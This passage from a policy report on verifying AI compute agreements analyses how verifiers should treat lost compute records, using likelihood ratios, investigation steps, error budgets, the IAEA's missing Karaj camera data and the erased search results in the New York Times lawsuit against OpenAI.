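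A notice should count as a self-report only if the operator sent it before the verifier challenged the record or announced an inspection that would cover it. This rule could be unfair to an operator that found a loss on Monday and received a challenge on Tuesday, while still within the 72-hour deadline. The hashed results of the operator's weekly checks would solve this problem. If the verifier already held the hash of a list that showed the file as missing, the operator could prove that it found the loss before the challenge, and the verifier could accept the notice as a self-report.

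If an operator discovers a loss only after an inspection is announced, reporting it should neither help nor harm the operator much. Many honest operators will do their most careful checks just before an inspection. The operator that reported a missing plutonium source, for example, had found the loss while preparing for the inspectors' visit.

#### Details that the verifier can check

A detailed report of a disk failure is harder to fake than a bare claim that a disk failed. The operator would have to invent the disk's serial number, the date of failure, the list of affected hashes, the purchase of a replacement and the power readings for the same hours, without contradicting records that the verifier or a third party already holds. The false story would also have to stay consistent through later updates. The operator does not need to provide every detail in the first notice, but a report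 that never becomes specific should earn little credit.

#### The risk of exposure

A cheating operator will compare the risks of reporting and staying silent. Suppose that random challenges have a 30 percent chance of finding a deliberate gap, and that the inquiry that follows has a 50 percent chance of establishing what happened. Staying silent then carries a 15 percent risk of exposure. A false report leads the verifier straight to the gap, but it also lets the operator offer its own explanation first. The operator is better off reporting if checks on reported losses expose only 5 percent of false stories, and better off staying silent if they expose 40 percent.

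More random challenges do not necessarily make reports more trustworthy. If challenges found 90 percent of deliberate gaps, a cheater who stayed silent would face a 45 percent risk, so falsely reporting an accidental loss would be the better choice even at a 40 percent risk. The verifier would catch more cheaters, but it would also receive more false reports, and each report would be weaker evidence of a real accident. To keep reports informative, the verifier would have to improve its checks on them at the same time.

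This calculation assumes that exposure would harm the operator equally in both cases. An agreement could instead set a higher penalty for an operator that had lied. Kaplow and Shavell's model applies the same maximum penalty to an offender caught after reporting nothing and one caught after reporting a lesser act. Any extra penalty should apply only to deliberate falsehoods. Otherwise, an operator that might guess the wrong cause in good faith would have a reason to say as little as possible.

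### Honest operators that did not notice a loss

Kaplow and Shavell list ignorance as one reason people fail to report, such as when a company may not know that it uses a regulated chemical. Similarly, an operator cannot report a missing record if it does not know the record is missing. In the opening example, honest operators fail to report 95 of their 950 losses, most of which they probably never noticed.

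A discovered gap is stronger evidence of cheating when honest operators are better at detecting their own losses. If they report 99 percent of their losses instead of 90 percent, only 9.5 of the 950 accidents go unreported, and a discovered gap means a 79 percent chance of cheating. The verifier can use this figure only for operators that detect losses that reliably. If honest operators with poor software notice and report only 60 percent of their losses, the chance of cheating after a discovered gap is 8 percent, and a verifier that assumed 99 percent reporting would wrongly put it at 79 percent.

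The verifier should therefore ask whether an honest operator would have noticed this particular loss by now. Under the illustrative clause, it should notice a deleted file within a week, whereas a damaged file may go unnoticed for four. Suppose the 130 unreported losses in the opening example divide as follows:

| | Accidents | Deliberate losses | Chance of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheduled check could have found the loss yet | 70 | 10 | 12.5% |
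| A scheduled check should already have found it | 25 | 25 | 50% |

The average is still 27 percent, but the verifier would now treat the two groups differently. It can infer little from an operator's silence about a file that was damaged ten days ago and is due for a hash check next week. But if the weekly list showed the file as missing a month ago and the operator never sent a notice, it is no longer plausible that the operator didn't know.

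A cheater could exploit the first group by damaging a file just after its hash check. To make this harder, the operator could check the four quarters of its store in a random order that the verifier reveals one week at a time. But a file checked in the first week of one cycle and the last week of the next would go seven weeks without a check.

If an operator skipped a check, the verifier should assume that the check would have found the gap. Otherwise, the easiest way for operators to appear innocent would be to skip checks. The EPA's policy applies a milder version of this idea by reducing penalties more for companies that find their violations through systematic checks than for those that find them by chance.

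Several unnoticed losses can also have a single cause. If a verifier finds two gaps at one site and treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds of cheating by 7 twice, which raises the probability from 5 to 72 percent. But if a bug made the weekly check skip the directory that held both files, the second gap adds almost no new evidence. The verifier needs to find out why the operator missed each loss before it counts them separately.

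### Lost electronic evidence in US courts

US courts face a similar problem when a party to a lawsuit has lost emails or other electronic files that its opponent wants to see. Federal judges handle such losses under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule dates from 2006, when it was numbered 37(f), and a rewritten version took effect in December 2015.

| | 2006 to 2015 | Since December 2015 |
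|---|---|---|
| Routine deletion | Except in exceptional circumstances, no sanctions under the federal rules if the loss resulted from the routine, good-faith operation of a computer system | No separate exemption, but judges can consider it when deciding whether the party took reasonable steps |
| Reasonable steps | Not mentioned in the rule | No measures under the rule if the party took reasonable steps to preserve the files |
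| Replacement | Not mentioned in the rule | No measures if the party can restore the files or obtain them elsewhere |
| Intent | Not mentioned in the rule, and courts disagreed about whether negligence was enough for severe sanctions | The most severe measures require intent to deprive the other party of the information |

The earlier version of the rule protected companies whose systems automatically deleted old emails, though good faith could require a company to suspend the deletion once it expected a lawsuit. The rule did not tell judges what to do when a company had been careless. Some courts allowed a jury to assume that files lost through negligence were damaging to the company, while others required bad faith. Companies responded by keeping far more data than they needed.

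Under the current version, a judge first asks whether the party had a duty to preserve the files, whether it lost them by failing to take reasonable steps, and whether they can be replaced. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm, such as letting the other side present evidence about the loss. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the files before presuming that they were unfavorable, telling the jury that it may or must presume so, or deciding the case against that party.

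The committee that drafted the rule gave an evidentiary reason for this restriction. A party that destroys a file to keep it from its opponent probably believes the file is damaging, while a party that loses one through carelessness might just as easily have lost something helpful to its own case. The likelihood ratio follows the same reasoning, since the verifier also needs to know whether the loss would be more likely if the record were incriminating.

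Much of the current rule would suit compute records. Permitted rotation is like routine deletion, and a deletion hold is like the duty to preserve files once a lawsuit is likely. The committee accepted that reasonable steps need not be perfect, and that a flood or a failed cloud service may destroy files despite them. An operator that had made its scheduled checks and kept a separate backup could rely on a similar standard. If it could regenerate the missing traffic with matching hashes, there would be no loss to penalize.

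Neither version of the rule gives explicit credit to a party that discloses a loss before its opponent discovers it, so an AI agreement would have to add that distinction. A judge can order a company to hand over emails and can question its staff under oath, which makes it easier to establish intent. A verifier has fewer ways to learn why a foreign government's data center lost a log. If the verifier could act only after proving intent, Cankaya's worst-case operator might never face consequences.

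Presuming cheating after every discovered gap would cause the opposite problem. With the figures in the opening example, the presumption would be wrong almost three times out of four. The parties cannot use the likelihood ratio alone to decide where to set the presumption between these two extremes or how severe to make it. They also need to compare the harm from a hidden training run with the harm from a false accusation.

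## Checking the explanation and deciding what follows

A likelihood ratio measures how suspicious a loss is, but the verifier has to investigate to find out what happened to the record. Cankaya wants a procedure that requires increasing disclosure and ends in a finding of error or malice, but lets the parties decide what it contains. The six steps below are one example. They start with preserving the evidence, because traces of a fault disappear quickly, and end with the most intrusive step, so that most inquiries can finish before the operator has revealed much.

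### Six steps of an investigation

#### Preserve the failed equipment

Staff who find a failed disk may restart the server, run a repair program or return the disk to its manufacturer, and any of these can destroy evidence. Under an AI agreement, they would instead disconnect the disk, copy whatever they can still read, and save the storage system's logs and scripts. The operator would send the verifier a hash of the copies, and both parties would seal the disk.

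This ensures that anyone who examines the disk later finds the same disk in the same state, though it does not reveal the cause. It exposes almost nothing, because the disk stays on the operator's premises. It fails if the operator swaps the disk before anyone seals it. Some evidence can also be lost even if nobody tampers with the disk, because a solid-state drive may keep erasing deleted data while it has power.

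#### Fix the timeline

The cause must lie between the last check that found the record and the first check that did not. In the invented notice from Site 12, the files disappeared between March 2 and March 9, so a power cut on February 27 could not explain the loss.

The verifier learns when the site does its maintenance, which is a fairly minor secret. The main weakness is that the operator writes most of the logs and could change the times in them. Entries whose hashes the verifier already holds are therefore much stronger evidence than the rest.

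#### Test the stated cause

If the operator blames a disk, there should be a serial number, a repair ticket and an order for a replacement. If it blames a script, the verifier can watch staff run the same script on dummy files and see whether it deletes the same kind of file. Cankaya's design assumes continuous monitoring of who enters the data center and which devices they handle, so the verifier need not rely only on the operator's account of a technician's visit.

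These records expose staff movements, suppliers and internal software, though the operator can show them on its own premises. The harder problem is that a real fault may have nothing to do with the loss. In the earlier storage estimate, about 560 of 45,000 drives failed each year, or 11 a week, so a cheat would always have a recently failed drive to blame. The operator could guard against suspicion of this by regularly sending the verifier a hash of its list of which records each drive holds. The list still would not show whether somebody had broken the drive on purpose.

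#### Compare independent records

Power readings can limit how much work the chips could have done. Suppose an idle chip draws 0.1 kilowatts and a fully loaded one draws 0.7. If 500 chips have no traffic records for six hours and used 1,200 kilowatt-hours in that time, the number of fully loaded chip-hours, *h*, follows from

*0.7h + 0.1 × (3,000 − h) = 1,200.*

This gives 1,500, so the verifier can halve its estimate of how much computing the gap could hide. Network captures from neighboring groups of chips may also show whether those groups exchanged data with the affected group, as they would in a large training run.

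Power readings show how busy the site was, but little about its models, and they cannot distinguish permitted from forbidden work. Chips that run below full power often do more work per kilowatt-hour, so the verifier should add a margin to any estimate of computing work based on power use. An outage that interrupted record-keeping may also have stopped the meters.

#### Restore the record or repeat the work

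A backup that matches the lost record's hash establishes what the record contained. If no copy survives and the record covered a training run, the operator can repeat the training from the last checkpoint before the gap and check whether the result matches the first checkpoint after it. Repeating everything would take as much computing as the original work. If the gap contains 20 intervals between checkpoints, the verifier could choose four at random to repeat, which would take a fifth of the computing.

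The verifier must already hold commitments to the checkpoints, or the operator could create new checkpoints to fit its explanation. A rerun inside the sealed environment reveals little beyond its result, but running it elsewhere would put the model weights and training data at risk. Even an honest rerun can fail to match the original result exactly, because small differences in hardware or software change the numbers slightly, so the parties need to agree on a tolerance. A successful rerun shows that the declared work leads to the declared result, but it rules out other work on the chips only if the declared work would have filled all the time available.

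#### Seek wider access

If doubt remains, the verifier could interview staff, send the sealed disk to a laboratory that both sides accept, or visit other rooms, much as the IAEA can ask for a special inspection. This step poses the greatest risk to the operator's secrets. Cankaya suggests that the operator could insist that inspection teams be made up of people from diverse backgrounds who watch each other.

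The operator may also refuse or stall. An agreement cannot prevent that, but it can set the outcome in advance, for example by classing a loss as unexplained if the inquiry is still open 90 days after the notice. The procedure would then always end, though sometimes without the decision between error and malice that Cankaya wants.

### The missing camera storage at Karaj

The IAEA faced such an unresolved loss at a workshop in Karaj, west of Tehran, which made rotor tubes and bellows for centrifuges that enrich uranium. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the agency access to recordings from cameras installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The cameras kept running, and Iran, the inspected party, kept the recordings, just as an AI operator keeps its own plaintext. The IAEA could view them if Iran returned to the deal.

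An attack, which Iran blames on Israel, damaged the workshop on June 23, 2021. Iran then removed the four cameras, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). The agency asked to see them on July 9 and again on August 12, but Iran did not offer access until August 30. On September 4, 73 days after the attack, inspectors found one camera destroyed, one severely damaged and two that appeared intact. They recovered the storage media from three cameras and sealed them without examining them. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing from its remains, and two days later the agency asked Iran to find them and explain their absence.

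Iran and the IAEA also disagreed about access to the Karaj workshop. They agreed on September 12 that inspectors could service the agency's equipment, but Iran turned inspectors away from the workshop on September 26, the IAEA reported that day. Iran argued that the agreement did not cover the workshop. The agency replied that it had not excluded any location.

In October, Iran also told the IAEA that Iranian security and judicial authorities were investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras, and it asked the agency to waive the cameras' legal immunity. The IAEA rejected the idea in its November 2021 report because it checks the cameras on delivery and keeps track of them from then on. It offered to let Iran examine them with inspectors present. By then, both Iran and the IAEA had placed seals on the remains of the destroyed camera, which included no fragment of the recording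 unit or the storage medium.

On December 15, Iran and the IAEA agreed that Iran could analyze a sample camera and that the agency would install new ones before the end of the month (IAEA, 2021). Arms Control Today's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* noted that this left the missing storage unexplained. Asked whether the storage could have vanished in the attack, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, answered, "We have doubts about that" (AFP, *UN nuclear chief casts 'doubt' on missing Iran data*, 2021). An unnamed Iranian official disputed his account and attributed the loss to the attack, according to Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA’s Account of Camera Memory at Iran’s Nuclear Site*.

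The new cameras were in place by the end of December. In January 2022 Iran told the agency it would make the parts in Esfahan instead, so inspectors sealed the machines at Karaj and removed the cameras, according to the IAEA's March 2022 report.

The IAEA's June 2022 report treats the data as lost. It concludes that the agency could not recover full continuity of knowledge about production of these parts since February 2021, and could not be certain that Karaj had made none before the new cameras arrived. The surviving data could still help the agency check future Iranian declarations for consistency. The report does not determine what happened to the missing storage.

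The lack of fragments weakens Iran's explanation but doesn't disprove it, since someone clearing the site after an explosion could have thrown them away. Inspectors might have settled the question by searching the debris in the first few days. For AI data centers, this is a reason to seal damaged equipment where it lies and to list in advance every room that inspectors may enter after an accident.

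### The erased search results in the New York Times lawsuit

In the second case, The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copying their articles to train its models. At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no efficient tools for searching its training data. It proposed that the publishers search the data themselves in a tightly controlled room in San Francisco, and the court ordered this arrangement, according to a motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026).

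OpenAI provided two virtual machines, which are computers that run as software inside another computer. *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit*, a reposted TechCrunch report, describes more than 150 hours of searches by the publishers' lawyers and experts since November 1. On November 14, OpenAI engineers erased all the programs and search results on one of the machines.

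The publishers told the court about the erasure on November 20. In their letter, they attributed it to OpenAI's engineers but gave no reason to think it was intentional, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. It remains unclear who first noticed the erasure. OpenAI recovered most of the data, but without the original folder structure and file names. By November 27, both sides had written to the judge about whether the data had been deleted or only reformatted, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (2024).

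There appears to be no public ruling on the erasure. The publishers say they spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run for them. A later order, issued on May 13, 2025, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York), directed OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise delete. That order arose from a separate dispute, not from the lost search results.

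The lost files were the publishers' own work, stored on a machine that OpenAI controlled. A verifier would run a similar risk in Cankaya's sealed environment. The agreed result leaves the operator's building, but any detailed working files used to produce it would have to stay there because they could contain confidential data. The environment could store two copies of those files on media sealed by both parties, and the parties could agree to have it release a hash of the files and their index after each session. They could then tell at once whether a recovered copy was complete, instead of arguing about whether someone had deleted or reformatted files.

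The dispute over ChatGPT conversations also has lessons for investigators. This account comes from the publishers' July 2026 motion for penalties against OpenAI, so it gives only their side. OpenAI has defended its position on the conversations as protecting users' privacy.

- The parties had selected a sample of 20 million conversations. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI replaced more than a million because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They argue that the sample now contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked up news articles. A verifier should likewise count a missing record as missing even if it accepts a substitute.
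- OpenAI first delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, and the judge told the company that the data were unusable. It supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026. An operator could restore a lost compute record and then black out everything a verifier needs, so the parties should agree on redactions before any loss occurs.
- The publishers allege that OpenAI had already built tools to search for their content while telling the court that it could not do so. If an operator says that it cannot regenerate a record, the verifier should test that claim as carefully as the stated cause.

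### Three findings and how to charge them

An inquiry under an AI agreement could end in one of three findings:

| Finding | Basis | Charge to the error budget | What else follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored | A copy or a regenerated record matches its hash and the verifier can use it | None | The operator lists the incident and fixes the cause |
| Explained but unrecovered | The stated cause fits the timeline and the independent records | All the computing that surviving evidence cannot account for or rule out | The operator fixes the cause |
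| Unexplained | Nobody can identify the cause, or the evidence contradicts the operator's account | The same | The loss also counts toward a smaller, separate limit, and the verifier may seek wider access |

The missing storage at Karaj would count as unexplained. OpenAI's recovered files, which lack their names and folders, would count as restored only if the publishers could still use them.

An innocent explanation does not reduce the amount counted against the error budget, because the gap in the records could hide just as much computing whether or not the loss was accidental. Where the size of a loss is unclear, the parties could count a deliberately high estimate, as some emissions rules do for missing monitoring data. The operator would then have a reason to look for better evidence.

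Unexplained losses could have a separate limit, perhaps a tenth of the national budget, or 69,000 chip-hours in any 12 months. If they were instead counted at double their size as a penalty, the total would no longer show how much computing was unaccounted for.

If the baseline trial counted only permanent losses, an alarm set at ten incidents a year is also based on permanent losses, and counting records restored from backup would produce more false alarms. The operator's register should still include restored records, since a site that has had to restore records from backup eight times in a year may be unable to do so the next time.

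### Responses to an overspent budget

The responses should become stronger as the unaccounted computing approaches the size of a forbidden training run. In the earlier example, the national budget of 10²⁴ operations was a tenth of such a run. The parties might agree on these steps:

| Total over 12 months | Chip-hours | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Above the budget | 690,000 | The operator keeps an extra copy of its records at another site, where the main system cannot delete it |
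| Twice the budget | 1.4 million | The verifier raises its random challenges from 300 to 1,000 a month |
| Three times the budget | 2.1 million | The operator switches off any machine whose work is going unrecorded until the recording works again |
| Five times the budget, or half a forbidden run | 3.5 million | The verifier refers the matter to the body that judges compliance |

The verifier should also refer a case at once, whatever the total, if the operator refuses one of these measures, if the inquiry shows that the operator destroyed a record on purpose, or if unexplained losses exceed their own limit.

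Each response has a drawback. Extra copies give thieves another target. More challenges expose more of the operator's data to the verifier, which a hostile verifier could misuse. Switching off 1,000 chips for a week loses the operator 168,000 chip-hours of work. The first three measures should therefore end when the total falls back below the budget.

#### Why overspending does not prove a violation

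Honest countries will sometimes exceed their budgets by chance. Suppose the country with 50 sites and 200 accidental losses a year loses an average of 3,000 chip-hours each time. Its expected total is 600,000, below its budget of 690,000. If every loss were the same size, the 12-month total would exceed the budget less than 2 percent of the time. Real losses vary in size, and if most are small and a few are several times the average (an exponential distribution), the figure rises to about 7 percent. Among 20 such countries, one or two would be over budget at any given moment even if none were cheating.

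Suppose further that 2 percent of countries are cheating, and that a cheating country has a 30 percent chance of being over budget. A country that is over budget would then have only about an 8 percent chance of being a cheat. Staying within budget does not prove innocence either, because a careful cheat would try to keep its total just below the limit.

One accident can take a country past every threshold in the table. The lost scheduler log from the earlier example covered 7.2 million chip-hours, more than a forbidden run would need. That is a good reason to refer the case quickly, but the compliance body would still have to determine what the chips did, using power readings, surviving traffic records and the findings of the inquiry. Exceeding the error budget should oblige the operator to accept closer checks. The body would need evidence of a forbidden run, or of an attempt to conceal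 one, to find that the operator broke the limit on training.

### Site 12 from notice to closure

The invented loss at Site 12 shows how the steps work together. After moving its storage on March 6, 2028, the operator could not find two days of traffic records from 1,000 chips. Suppose the country's other losses over the previous 12 months total 672,000 chip-hours and do not change during the inquiry.

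| Date | Event | Site 12 loss, in chip-hours | National total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 10 | The operator sends its notice | 48,000 (provisional) | 720,000 |
| March 11 | Both parties seal the old disks, and the operator sends a hash of the storage logs | 48,000 | 720,000 |
| March 17 | The operator reports that the old disks are blank | 48,000 | 720,000 |
| March 20 | The verifier watches a test of the transfer script | 48,000 | 720,000 |
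| March 31 | Regenerated traffic matches the hashes for 36,000 chip-hours | 12,000 | 684,000 |
| April 6 | Power readings rule out another 3,000 | 9,000 | 681,000 |
| April 21 | The parties close the inquiry | 9,000 (final) | 681,000 |

The provisional charge puts the country 30,000 chip-hours over its budget on March 10. The operator must start keeping an extra copy of its records elsewhere, but nobody accuses it of anything.

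The blank disks are less suspicious than they first appear, because site rules required staff to wipe old disks within two days of a move. Maintenance records show that two technicians wiped these disks on March 8, the day before the weekly check found the gap, and building monitoring confirms that both were in the storage room. The wiping rule was careless because it let staff erase the old disks before anyone had checked the new copies, but it was three years old and had applied to earlier moves.

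The operator suspects that its transfer script skips any file that another program is using. Its staff run the script on 10,000 dummy files, 200 of them open in another program, and it skips exactly those 200. According to the operator's log, the weekly hash check was reading the missing files when the transfer reached them. The verifier had received a hash of that log on March 9. The verifier had also chosen which quarter of the store to check that week, so the operator could not easily have arranged the overlap.

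By March 31 the national total is back below the budget, and the duty to keep extra copies lapses. The remaining 12,000 chip-hours belong to 250 chips, which used 5,700 kilowatt-hours over the two days. With the same power figures as before, that energy allows for 7,500 chip-hours at full load. The verifier adds 20 percent for chips running below full power, which gives 9,000 chip-hours.

Before closing the inquiry, the verifier challenges 300 random records from the same storage move and finds no other gap, so the script probably did not skip many more files. The parties agree to classify the loss as "explained but unrecovered." The operator corrects the script and forbids staff from wiping old disks until every file on the new ones has passed a hash check. The deletion hold ends, so rotation can remove the surviving evidence from May 20 as planned. The 9,000 chip-hours stay in the national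 total until March 2029.

If the script had copied all 10,000 dummy files correctly, the charge would still have been 9,000 chip-hours. But the finding would have been unexplained, the loss would have used 13 percent of the separate limit, and the verifier could have asked to interview the two technicians.
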